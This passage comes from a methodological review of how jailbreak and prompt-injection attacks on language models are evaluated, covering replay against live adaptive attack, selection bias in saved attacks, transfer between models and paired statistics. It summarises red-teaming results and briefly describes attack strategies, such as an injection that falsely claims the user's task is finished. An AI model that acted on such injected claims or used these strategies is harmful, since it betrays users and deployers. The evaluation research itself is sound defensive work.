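The second experiment, *Turn Surgery*, is closer to attacker-turn replay. It replaces one reply, then sends the remaining recorded user messages while the model writes new replies. Li and colleagues applied it to 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole instruction at once. In 151 of them (63.7%), at least one of these replacements improved the final score. Averaged across positions, with each conversation weighted equally, 31.5% of replacements helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% did harm. How close the reply was to the end of the conversation hardly mattered.

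Li and colleagues had picked conversations that went badly, so some would have improved on any second run. They therefore reran 40 Qwen3-14B conversations with and without the replacement. Of 219 pairs of runs, the replacement did better in 57, worse in 35 and the same in 127. Its average advantage was 0.085, with a confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.154. Replies do affect what a model does later, but most individual replies make no measurable difference to the final score.

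Li and colleagues specify that their effects "exclude effects mediated through later user adaptation", and this exclusion is the most important part of the paper for judging attacks. Changing a model's reply can affect the outcome because the model then reads a different history and because the user may write a different next message. The experiments measure only the effect of the changed history, since they hold the user's messages fixed, but an adaptive attacker's advantage comes largely from changing those messages in response to the model. The user messages in the experiments also mostly supplied new pieces of a task, and such messages probably suit a changed reply better than an attacker's would.

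### Targets that remember earlier attempts

The target's memory matters even without replay. Jain and colleagues usually had the target start each attempt afresh, but they also ran 216 battles to test what happens when it remembers earlier attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked three models on three tasks: writing up a meeting, keeping a password secret and deciding on a conference paper. The attacker was told either that the target starts afresh or that it remembers, and in half of the battles this was wrong.

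| Attacker's instructions | Target starts afresh | Target remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a target that starts afresh | 31 of 54 | 17 of 54 |
| Written for a target that remembers | 2 of 54 | 8 of 54 |

With the first set of instructions, memory reduced the attacker's successes from 31 to 17. Nearly all of this drop came from the meeting task, where successes fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. They fell only from 13 to 11 in the password task and stayed at 5 in the conference task. Memory probably helps when repeated attempts look suspicious together, but these results don't show that it generally makes models safer.

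The attacker won only 8 of 54 battles against targets with memory when its instructions suited such targets, but 17 when it had the wrong instructions. The suitable instructions therefore seem to have been worse at producing attacks, and comparing the 31 wins with the 8 mixes a change in the target's memory with a change in the attacker's instructions. The attacker did worst, winning 2 of 54, when it was told to expect a continuing conversation but the target had no memory of one. Its messages may have relied on earlier exchanges that the target couldn't see, much as those in a drifting script do.

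A replay test has to reproduce the memory conditions of the original attack. If an evaluator sends fifteen saved attempts to a target in one continuous conversation, the target sees fourteen earlier attempts before the last one. If the original target saw each attempt in a new session, the replay is testing a different threat. Real attackers who can open new sessions will do so if the target's memory works against them, so the version without memory is often more relevant.

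### Drift and lost search

Replay weakens an attacker through drift and also through the loss of *search*, the chance to try something, see it fail and try something else. Single saved prompts, lists of attempts sent to fresh sessions and the threat snapshots in b3 can't drift, but replaying them still rules out search. Drift therefore can't explain why Jain and colleagues' replayed lists worked less well on new targets.

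A multi-turn script has both problems, and evaluators can separate them by running three tests on the same goals. The first replays the script. The second gives a live attacker one conversation with no retries, and the third gives it many conversations. Suppose the success rates are 10%, 25% and 60%. Responding to the target within a conversation would then account for 15 percentage points of the gap, and searching across conversations would account for 35.

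The split is only approximate. A saved script often comes from a long search against the source model, so it may contain a better idea than a live attacker's first try, which could make the first gap negative. Some attack programs also search within a conversation by withdrawing and rewriting messages that the target refused. The second gap also depends on how many retries the evaluator allows, as Zhang and colleagues showed by setting budget limits in MT-JailBench.

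The two problems also need different repairs. An evaluator could have a language model rewrite each saved message just enough to fit the new target's last reply, while keeping the original plan. This would remove much of the drift with little extra work, although the rewriting model would then be part of the attacker, and the evaluator would have to use the same one for every target. Rewriting wouldn't restore the search, because a plan that depends on a weakness the new target doesn't have will still fail, even if its messages fit the conversation. Only a new attempt with a different plan can show whether the target has a weakness of its own.

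## Whether replayed attacks rank systems correctly

Replayed attacks can rank systems fairly only if the attacks are not biased for or against any system. But people who collect attacks usually try them on one model and keep those that work, and this selection alone makes that model look weaker than the others.

### The bias from keeping only successes

Suppose an attacker writes many attacks, each with probability *p* of working on the source model and *q* of working on another target. An evaluator tries each attack once on the source model and saves the ones that succeed. An attack with *p* = 0.8 is then twice as likely to be saved as one with *p* = 0.4.

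Write E[*p*] for the average of *p* over all the attacks, saved or not. When the evaluator replays the saved attacks, the expected success rates are

on the source model: E[*p*²] / E[*p*]

on the other target: E[*pq*] / E[*p*]

Both formulas weight each attack by *p*, its chance of having entered the collection. Now suppose that the two models are equally robust, so E[*p*] = E[*q*], and that their weaknesses are unrelated, so E[*pq*] = E[*p*] × E[*q*]. The rate on the other target simplifies to E[*q*], its true average. The rate on the source model is higher by

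E[*p*²] / E[*p*] − E[*p*] = Var(*p*) / E[*p*]

where Var(*p*), the variance, measures how much the attacks differ in their chance of working on the source model.

For example, if 10% of attacks work half the time on the source model and the rest never work, the average success rate is 5%. Only successful attacks are saved, so they all come from that 10%, and replaying them on the source model succeeds 50% of the time. On an equally robust model with unrelated weaknesses, they succeed 5% of the time, like any other attacks.

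A bias this large can reverse a ranking. If the average attack success rate on the other target were 40%, eight times the source model's, replayed attacks would still succeed less often on that target (40%) than on the source model (50%).

Shared weaknesses reduce the bias. If *p* and *q* have the same average and variance and a correlation of *r*, the gap between the two equally robust models becomes (1 − *r*) × Var(*p*) / E[*p*]. A correlation of 0.5 would cut the 45-point gap in the example to 22.5 points. The gap disappears if both models fail on the same attacks, or if every attack has the same chance of working.

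The attacker in this calculation never adapts. One who writes each attempt in response to the source model's replies will probably widen the gap.

Checking attacks more carefully before saving them can also make the bias worse. Suppose 10% of attacks work 20% of the time on the source model, another 10% work 80% of the time, and the rest never work. If the evaluator saves attacks after one success, replays succeed 68% of the time on the source model. If the evaluator requires two successes out of two, this rises to 76%. Under either rule, replays succeed only 10% of the time on an equally robust model with unrelated weaknesses.

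### An earlier warning from language tests

Researchers who build tests of language understanding have met this problem too. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made four tests harder by removing the questions that were easy for a chosen "adversary" model. They repeated this with 18 adversary models and compared the resulting rankings.

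The filtered tests were harder for nearly all the models, and especially for those built on the same pretrained model as the adversary. Even excluding those pairings, the ranking depended on the choice of adversary. Stronger models still tended to rank higher on two of the tests, but filtering with a strong adversary badly distorted the order on the other two.

One reason is that the scores ended up very close together. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and a few questions could change a model's rank.

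Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Attack collections can have a similar problem, because an evaluator who saves every apparent success also saves attacks that the judge wrongly scored as successes. The judge may repeat these mistakes on replay, especially on the source model.

Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same unfairness in two tests whose questions people had written to fool particular models. Writing such questions is closer to what red teamers do, but two tests were too few for a firm conclusion.

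### Sixty-two saved attacks on three models

Jain and colleagues ran the most direct test of this bias for attacks on language models. The attacker won 108 of their 945 live battles. They selected the 62 wins that had a complete record of the attacker's inputs and met a more conservative scoring rule. Of these, 12 were against Claude Opus 4.6, 12 against GPT-5.4 and 38 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each successful attack produced a list of inputs, ending with the one that worked. Replaying every list three times on each of the three models made 558 trials. Every input went to a fresh session, and a trial ended at the first success or when the list ran out.

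The lists succeeded in 125 of 186 trials on their own source model (67.2%, 95% confidence interval 58.1% to 75.8%) and in 44 of 372 trials on the other two models (11.8%, interval 7.3% to 17.2%). About a third of the replays on the source model failed, even though the attacks had already succeeded against it. Chance is the most likely cause, although the models may also have changed since the original battles.

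The results depended heavily on which model the lists came from.

| Lists developed against | Success on Opus 4.6 | Success on GPT-5.4 | Success on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (12 lists) | 16 of 36 (44%) | 5 of 36 (14%) | 3 of 36 (8%) |
| GPT-5.4 (12 lists) | 1 of 36 (3%) | 25 of 36 (69%) | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (38 lists) | 3 of 114 (3%) | 6 of 114 (5%) | 84 of 114 (74%) |

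An evaluator who had only the attacks developed against Opus would conclude that Opus is the weakest of the three and Gemini the most robust, which is the reverse of the live result. The attacks developed against Gemini make it look by far the weakest and the other two almost perfect. The attacks developed against GPT-5.4 make GPT-5.4 and Gemini look equally weak. The confidence intervals are wide, especially for the sets of 12 lists. On the Opus lists, the interval is 25% to 67% for Opus and 0% to 25% for Gemini.

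Attacks transferred much more easily from GPT-5.4 to Gemini (26 successes) than from Gemini to GPT-5.4 (6 successes). If attackers had written the same single texts for every model, the two counts should have been about equal, because each would be the number of attacks that work on both models.

The stopping rule may explain part of this. Each battle ended when the attacker won, so an attacker could beat Gemini with a trick that GPT-5.4 resists and never try a stronger one. Against GPT-5.4, the attacker had to continue until it found a trick that worked, which may often have been enough to beat Gemini too. But there are only 12 lists from GPT-5.4, so the cause could also be that they came from a few tasks on which Gemini happens to be weak.

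### Replay and live attack side by side

Jain and colleagues also combined the lists in several ways. The table gives each model's replay success rate next to its live rate from the main experiment.

| | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, all 62 lists | 10.8% | 19.4% | 60.8% |
| Replay, equal weight for each source model | 16.6% | 29.5% | 51.4% |
| Replay, without the target's own lists | 2.7% | 7.3% | 40.3% |
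| Live attack | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The models rank in the same order in all four rows, but the gaps between them differ greatly. In live battles, attackers succeeded about twice as often against Gemini as against Opus. In replay, that ratio was nearly six with all the lists and fifteen without each target's own lists.

The rates in the replay rows aren't directly comparable with the live ones. The live rates include the 837 battles that the attackers lost, while every replayed list had already succeeded once. The replay also used the stricter scoring rule and left out any task on which no attack had succeeded. This selection widened the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 before the replay began. The attackers had won 53 battles against Gemini and 30 against GPT-5.4, a ratio of 1.8, but 38 and 12 of these wins entered the replay, a ratio of 3.2.

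The agreement on order is also weaker evidence than it looks. The only clear live result was that Gemini did worst, and replay also ranked it last partly because most of the lists were developed against Gemini. Of Gemini's 29 failures on lists developed against other models, 26 came from the 12 lists developed against GPT-5.4. If Jain and colleagues had saved only the attacks on Opus, replay would have ranked Gemini first.

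### Transfer with other models

In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well 13 kinds of attack transfer between models. They developed prompts on DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two small open models, then sent them to three other open models. The average success rate on the new targets ranged from 3.7% to 43.4%, depending on the kind of attack.

They also report a *transfer ratio*, the success rate on the new target divided by the rate on the source model. The average ratio ranged from 0.14 to 2.62, and three kinds of attack had ratios above 1, so they worked better on the new targets. Xu and colleagues suggest that a prompt that fails on a well-defended source model can still break a weaker one. The ratio can exceed 1 because their collection includes failed prompts, unlike the 62 lists in the previous experiment.

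A transfer ratio alone can't show whether an attack transfers well. A ratio of 0.5 could mean that the attack suits only its source model, or that it transfers perfectly to a target that is twice as robust. One very robust source model can also largely determine an average of ratios. DrAttack, which had the ratio of 2.62, succeeded only 2.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and averaged 11.4% on the new targets, which would give a ratio of more than 4 for Claude alone.

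In *TROJail*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) transferred the attacker itself between target models instead of replaying its transcripts. They trained four copies of a small language model to jailbreak over several messages, each against a different target model, and then ran every copy live against all four targets. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests on which the attacker succeeded within three attempts.

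| Attacker trained against | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% | 80.2% | 85.5% | 88.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.3% | 83.8% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.3% | 75.5% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.3% | 48.0% | 86.3% | 93.8% |

Mistral is the weakest target in every row and Qwen the second weakest. The order of Llama and Gemma depends on the attacker. If the attacker trained on one of them, that one looks weaker. With the attacker trained on Mistral, Gemma ranks slightly below Llama on HarmBench but above it on two other sets of harmful requests. So even an attacker that can respond to each target has some bias from the model it trained on. Replayed transcripts are probably more biased, since they can't adjust at all.

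An attacker's success on other models also depends on which model it was trained against. Averaged over all three sets of requests, the attacker trained against Mistral succeeded 55.9% of the time on the three models it hadn't trained against, compared with 84.6% for the attacker trained against Gemma. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a more robust training target forces the attacker to learn more general strategies.

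Part of this difference arises because the averages cover different targets. The Mistral attacker's average includes both of the harder models, Llama and Gemma, while the Gemma attacker's includes only Llama. But the Gemma attacker also did much better on Llama (71.3% against 45.3% on HarmBench), so the paper's explanation still looks plausible. It also fits the easy transfer from GPT-5.4 to Gemini.

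### The same systems under static and adaptive attack

Another way to check replay is to test the same systems with fixed and adaptive attacks and compare the rankings. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) does this for two ways of training a model to resist jailbreaks. Both teach the model to respond to a disguised harmful request as it would to the plain version, which it already refuses.

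The older method, BCT, trains the model on refusals it wrote in advance. The newer one, OPCT, has the model write new replies to the disguised requests throughout training. It then adjusts the model according to how likely the original model would be to give each reply to the plain request.

The static test used one saved jailbreak for each of nearly 100 harmful requests. For the adaptive test, Han and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each model, defended or undefended. Each attacker then had eight sessions of five attempts for each of 83 requests.

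| Model | Test | No defence | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Static | 31.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Adaptive | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Static | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Adaptive | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Static | 36.2% | 0% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Adaptive | 94% | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from the paper's tables, and its main text gives lower adaptive rates for BCT on the two Qwen models.

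The static test correctly ranked the undefended models last, but it often didn't distinguish between the two defences. On Qwen3-4B, both defences had a 0% attack success rate on the static test, while the adaptive attacker succeeded 16.9% of the time against BCT and never against OPCT. On Qwen3-8B, OPCT did better on both tests. On gpt-oss-20b, the defences' static results differed by only one successful attack.

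The ties are unsurprising because both defences had trained on jailbreaks like those in the static test. BCT may have learned to recognize that style, while OPCT may have learned something more general. The adaptive attacker also had forty attempts per request instead of one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of extra attempts.

Both tests also gave BCT a perfect score on gpt-oss-20b, but the training had damaged the model so badly that its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8%. A model this damaged may also fail to give harmful answers, so the perfect score is poor evidence of robustness.

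Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, found a clearer case of two models that look alike until someone attacks them. They studied models that developers had given new skills by *merging*, which means adding a specialized model's weight changes to a general model's weights. Their static test used undisguised harmful requests.

Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B complied with similar shares of plain requests, but adding text found by a gradient search raised Qwen's rate much more. On a sample of 50 requests, the search raised compliance from 24% to 48% for the original Qwen and from 20% to 22% for the original Llama. After a merge that added mathematical skill, both models complied with at most 10% of the plain requests, and a longer search raised the rates to 40% for Qwen and 12% for Llama.

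This shows that refusing plain requests is a poor guide to robustness, but it isn't evidence against replay. Ma and colleagues also tried six published jailbreak templates on every request and counted a success if any of them worked. This fixed list succeeded 66% to 76% of the time on the Qwen merges and 22% to 24% on the Llama merges. It therefore ranked the models in the same order as the gradient attack did, with a larger gap between them. It may have helped that the templates were already public and not written for either merged model.

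A fixed list of attacks can rank models only if some of the attacks succeed, and very few may succeed against recent models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that static disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, compared with several percent for adaptive attacks.

Adaptive attacks can rank the same systems differently, so a static ranking that differs from an adaptive one isn't necessarily wrong. Xu and colleagues tested PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which both revise their prompts based on the target's replies. PAIR succeeded 54.5% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 14% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AutoDAN-Turbo reversed the order, succeeding 11.5% of the time on Gemini and 18.5% on Claude. A fair test of replay would check whether its ranking differs from those of several adaptive attacks more than those rankings differ from each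 other.

### Building a fairer collection

The simplest fix is to take the same number of attacks from every model in the comparison, or to give each source model equal weight. Every target then faces the same share of attacks developed against it. But these attacks still affect targets differently, because a target's results on them depend on how reliably a saved attack works again, not on how hard the attack was to find.

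Suppose 1% of all attacks always work on model X, while 20% work a quarter of the time on model Y. An average attack succeeds 1% of the time on X and 5% on Y, so Y is weaker. But attacks saved from X work again every time, while those saved from Y work again only 25% of the time. If the two models' weaknesses are unrelated and half the collection comes from each, replayed attacks succeed 50.5% of the time on X and 15% on Y, making X look weaker. Similarly, in the 62 lists, attacks on Opus worked again 44% of the time, compared with about 70% for the other two models, so equal weighting favors Opus simply because its failures are less repeatable.

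Balancing also doesn't correct comparisons with a model that wasn't among the sources. None of the replayed attacks were developed against a newly released model, so it will tend to look more robust than the older models even if it isn't.

Leaving out each target's own attacks removes this problem. In the example of X and Y, it gives the correct rates of 1% and 5%. In the b3 benchmark, it left the ranking unchanged. But it works less well when some of the models are closely related. Suppose two versions of one company's model share all their weaknesses, a third model has unrelated ones, and all three are equally robust. With the numbers from the first example in this section, each of the related models would fail on 50% of the other's attacks and 5% of the third model's, for an average of 27.5%. The third model would fail on 5% of the attacks from the other two. The evaluator therefore also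 has to leave out attacks from models related to the target.

Leaving out different attacks for each target also means the targets no longer face identical inputs, which was the main reason for using replay. An evaluator can restore identical inputs by comparing two models only on attacks developed against a third. In the data from Jain and colleagues, the lists developed against Gemini succeeded 3 times on Opus and 6 times on GPT-5.4, out of 114 trials each. The GPT-5.4 lists succeeded once on Opus and 26 times on Gemini, out of 36 each. The Opus lists succeeded 5 times on GPT-5.4 and 3 times on Gemini, also out of 36 each. This method ranks Gemini as slightly more robust than GPT-5.4, contrary to the live result. Only the difference between Opus and Gemini is large, and the sample is too small to establish the rest of the order.

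A third option is to develop all the attacks on models outside the comparison, much as *Jailbreak Distillation* does with small models. Every target then faces the same attacks, none of which were developed against it, but a target that resembles a model used to develop them will still look weaker than it should.

The main drawback is that attacks developed on a small outside model may not work on other models. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) used gradients to develop attacks on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and then sent them to larger targets. The attacks succeeded about 6% of the time on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, and about two and a half times as often on HarmBench. The success rate levelled off after the first few steps of the search, so a longer search on the small model wouldn't have helped much. A robust outside model may be a better choice,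 because the results from *TROJail* suggest that attacks that beat a robust model may transfer better.

Evaluators can also avoid the selection bias by saving failed attacks as well as successful ones. If they replay a random sample of everything an attacker wrote, the expected rates are E[*p*] and E[*q*], or 5% for each model in the first example. This needs many more replays, because most attacks fail, as they did in the b3 game. It also doesn't remove the bias that arises when attackers write their attempts in response to a particular model, so the sample should still come from several sources.

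Whatever collection they use, evaluators should report the ranking separately for each source model, since they already have the data to do so. If one model does worst on the attacks from every source, as Mistral did against all four attackers in *TROJail*, a buyer has good reason to think it is weaker. But when two models change places depending on the source, as Llama and Gemma did, an average over the sources can hide that their order depends on which attacks were saved.

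## How much statistical power paired comparisons gain

When two models face the same attacks, neither can look weaker just because it faced stronger attacks, so a smaller test can detect a real difference between them. How much smaller depends on how often the two models fail on the same attacks.

### Counting the disagreements

Suppose attacks from a large pool succeed 20% of the time on target A and 15% on target B. An evaluator sends each attack once to each target and sorts the results into a two-by-two table.

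| | Succeeds on B | Fails on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on A | 12% | 8% | 20% |
| Fails on A | 3% | 77% | 80% |
| Total | 15% | 85% | 100% |

The attacks that broke both targets (12%) or neither (77%) don't help tell the targets apart. The five-point gap comes entirely from the *discordant pairs*, the attacks that broke only A (8%) or only B (3%).

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, which here are the attacks that broke either A or B but not both. If A and B are equally robust, each of these attacks is as likely to have broken one as the other. With 338 shared attacks, the evaluator would expect about 27 to break only A and 10 to break only B. A fair coin tossed 37 times gives a split at least that uneven 0.8% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Even a very small test can be enough if the disagreements are lopsided. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated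 Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), two methods disagree on nine of 20 problems, and eight of the nine favour the same method. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 3.9% of the time.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) applied the test to attacks, comparing two variants of the same 100 prompts. Against a defended Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first variant worked 52 times and the second 28. The *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the variants were equally good, was 3 in a million. Together with the totals, this implies that 26 prompts worked only in the first variant and 2 only in the second. An unpaired test on the same totals would give a *p*-value of about 5 in 10,000.

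With another kind of attack, both variants failed on Sonnet all 100 times. This left no discordant pairs, so the test couldn't detect any difference between the variants. Attacks that always succeed produce no discordant pairs either. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a method that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often can't help distinguish them, even if it succeeds 90% of the time.

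### How many attacks a comparison needs

Evaluators usually plan for a 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of finding a difference between equally robust targets, and for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a chosen size. The number of attacks needed is then about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *d*²

where *d* is the gap to detect and *V* is the variance that one attack, or one pair of results, contributes to the estimated gap.

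With separate attacks for each target, the two variances add, so *V* = 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.2875. Detecting the five-point gap takes about 900 attacks per target. With shared attacks, *V* is the share of discordant pairs minus the squared gap, or 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05² = 0.1075. About 340 attacks are then enough, and the evaluator has to generate and judge about 680 replies instead of 1,800.

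Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general rule:

variance with pairing = variance without pairing − 2 × Cov(A, B) / *n*

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if attacks that work on A also tend to work on B. In the table, it is 0.12 − 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.09.

If the targets' weaknesses are unrelated, the covariance is zero and pairing adds no precision. Only 3% of attacks (0.20 × 0.15) would then break both targets, while 17% would break only A and 12% only B. *V* becomes 0.17 + 0.12 − 0.05² = 0.2875, the same as without pairing, so the evaluator again needs about 900 attacks. Using the same attacks on both targets still saves the work of writing a second set.

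Pairing can reduce precision. If no attack breaks both targets, the evaluator needs about 1,090 shared attacks. A collection saved from several models may contain few attacks that break both targets, since saved attacks tend to work best on their source model.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured the gain on 40 pairs of models that had answered the same benchmark questions. An unpaired test would have needed between 1.33 and 5.39 times as many questions, with a median of 2.15. The gain was close to 1 / (1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results. In the example of A and B, *r* is 0.63, so the gain is about 2.7. But these benchmarks tested ordinary abilities, where questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for others. Models may share fewer weaknesses to attacks, as with Opus's leaked passwords and Gemini's forged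 reviews, so the gain may be smaller.

Sample sizes for paired tests are easy to miscalculate. Kotawala found that taking the number of attacks per target from a common unpaired calculator and multiplying it by 1 − *r* gives about half the number needed. For rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 items instead of 1,028. A slip in Miller's paper leads to an overestimate instead. The paper lists the variance reduction from a correlation of 0.5 as a third, but its own formula gives a half. With this correction, the paper's example of detecting a three-point gap needs about 730 questions instead of 969.

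Most public attack sets are smaller than that. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that they typically contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that some papers use only 40 or 50. If 11% of the results are discordant, as in the table, a comparison on 100 shared attacks can reliably detect a gap of about nine percentage points, and a comparison on 500 can detect a gap of about four. Many published differences between defences are smaller than nine points.

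Sending each attack several times also helps, but only up to a point. Miller splits the variance of the gap into two parts:

*V* = *ω*² + (*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²) / *K*

Here *K* is the number of times each target receives each attack, and *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² measure how much each target's results vary when it gets the same attack again. The remaining part, *ω*², measures how much the true gap between the targets varies from one attack to the next. Repeats don't reduce it. In Miller's example of a single model's score, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third and asking it four times reduces it by half, but more repeats can never reduce it by more than two thirds. After a few repeats, adding new attacks is therefore more useful than repeating the same ones.

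### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

All these calculations treat the attacks as independent, but saved attacks often aren't. A collection may contain fifty rewordings of one trick, several attacks on the same goal, or repeated trials of the same text. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) had this problem because its 500 pairs of programming runs came from only 100 tasks. The paper acknowledges that McNemar's test wrongly treats the five pairs from each task as independent, so it also reports how many tasks got better or worse.

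Survey researchers measure the loss of information with the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1965 book by Kish. For groups of equal size, it is approximately

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of attacks in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. If the attacks in a group are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and nothing is lost. If they always succeed or fail together, *ρ* is 1 and each group counts as a single attack.

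Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 attacks, consisting of 50 rewordings of each of 100 ideas, with *ρ* = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the collection carries about as much information as 320 independent attacks. Adding more rewordings hardly helps, since even a million per idea would raise that number only to about 333 (100 / 0.3).

This also matters when every attack fails. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs 299 independent failed attempts, with no successes, to rule out a 1% success rate with a 5% risk of error. The 5,000 grouped attacks would be only just enough, and the conclusion would apply only to attacks like those in the collection.

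Real benchmarks can lose even more precision when their questions are correlated. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. The correlation within a rule is about 0.9, so thousands of questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this widens the error bars from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points, and the test can't distinguish between Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1.

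Automated attackers can produce the same kind of repetition. In November, Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger collection of successful attacks had produced a weaker defence. This news story was based on the research in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

He and colleagues ran two attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 new tasks. The most successful kind broke the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

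He and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the programs find one trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and keep rewording it. To test this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack overrode the user's request, and reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well these strategies explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell early in the run. A new attacker that earned extra reward for finding new strategies reached about 0.60. These scores fit the explanation, though they depend on a language model's judgement.

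The evidence that the larger collection gave worse protection is weaker. The 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 of 40 tasks, and an unpaired test gives a *p*-value of about 0.1. McNemar's test would be better, since both copies faced the same tasks. The difference would be significant under that test if no more than two tasks went against the trend, but the two rates don't show how many did. The larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups He and colleagues tried, but the other gaps were only one or two tasks.

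Anyone who replays a large collection of attacks should still count its strategies as well as its texts. Comparing the wording isn't enough to count strategies, because two injections can use the same strategy in almost entirely different words. Zorz notes that RL-Hammer could pass its own variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

### Error bars for groups of attacks

Once the evaluator has grouped the attacks, Miller's formula for paired and clustered results gives the right error bar. Write *d* for the difference between the two targets' results on one attack, and subtract the average difference from each *d*. Add up these deviations within each group to get *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on. The standard error of the gap, which measures how far it typically strays from its true value by chance, is then

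√(*D*₁² + *D*₂² + … + *D*_G²) / *n*

for *G* groups and *n* attacks. If the deviations within a group point in different directions, they partly cancel out. If they all point the same way, they add up, and the error bar widens. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error of a single model's score was three times as large after correcting for the groups.

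For a comparison, correlation within a group matters only in the differences between the two targets' results. If every rewording of a trick works on both targets, all the differences are zero and the repetition does little harm. But when the trick works on only one target, fifty rewordings repeat the same difference fifty times instead of providing fifty independent observations.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention, sent each of 120 prompts to four models five times. It corrected the overall rates for a design effect of 5.90 but did not apply this correction to comparisons between models, because all the models had answered the same prompts, which made those comparisons more precise. Skipping the correction won't always be safe with attacks. Even on ordinary benchmark questions, Kotawala found that when questions were grouped by subject, the number of neighbouring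 ranks a leaderboard couldn't reliably separate rose from four out of nine to six.

Jain and colleagues used each of the 62 saved lists nine times in their replay experiment. To account for this grouping, they calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole lists, keeping all nine trials of a list together. For attacks replayed on a new target, this gave an interval of 7.3% to 17.2%. Treating the 372 trials as independent would have given about 8.5% to 15.1%. The wider interval is what they would expect from only about 160 independent trials.

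### More precision about a biased answer

Pairing reduces the error that comes from chance. It does nothing about *bias*, the difference between the truth and the average result of many repeated tests. The two combine as

mean squared error = bias² + *V* / *n*

Adding attacks reduces only the second term. Suppose we want to know how two targets would compare under live attack, and replay exaggerates the gap by ten points because most of the attacks were recorded against one of them. With *V* = 0.1075, the typical error is 10.2 points with 340 attacks and 10.0 points with 10,000.

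More attacks can make a wrong conclusion more likely. Suppose A and B are equally robust to live attackers, but a biased collection produces the results in the two-by-two table, with 8% of attacks breaking only A and 3% breaking only B. An evaluator has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference with 340 attacks, and over 99% with 1,000. The test correctly detects a difference in how the targets respond to this collection, but the evaluator will probably report that A is less robust.

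A small live test can therefore be more accurate than a very large replay. If a live test has no bias and no pairing, with *V* = 0.2875, and replay is off by ten points, 29 live goals per target give the same typical error as an unlimited number of replayed attacks. If replay is off by only two points, it takes about 720. Live tests also have some bias because they depend on the chosen attacker, but the calculation shows that the size of replay's bias matters more than the size of the collection. Evaluators can estimate replay's bias only by running some live attacks.

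### Pairing live attacks

Live attacks can also benefit from pairing. The attacker writes a different text for each target, so the evaluator can't compare results text by text. But the evaluator can give every target the same goals, attacker and budget, and compare results goal by goal, so that no target gets easier goals by chance.

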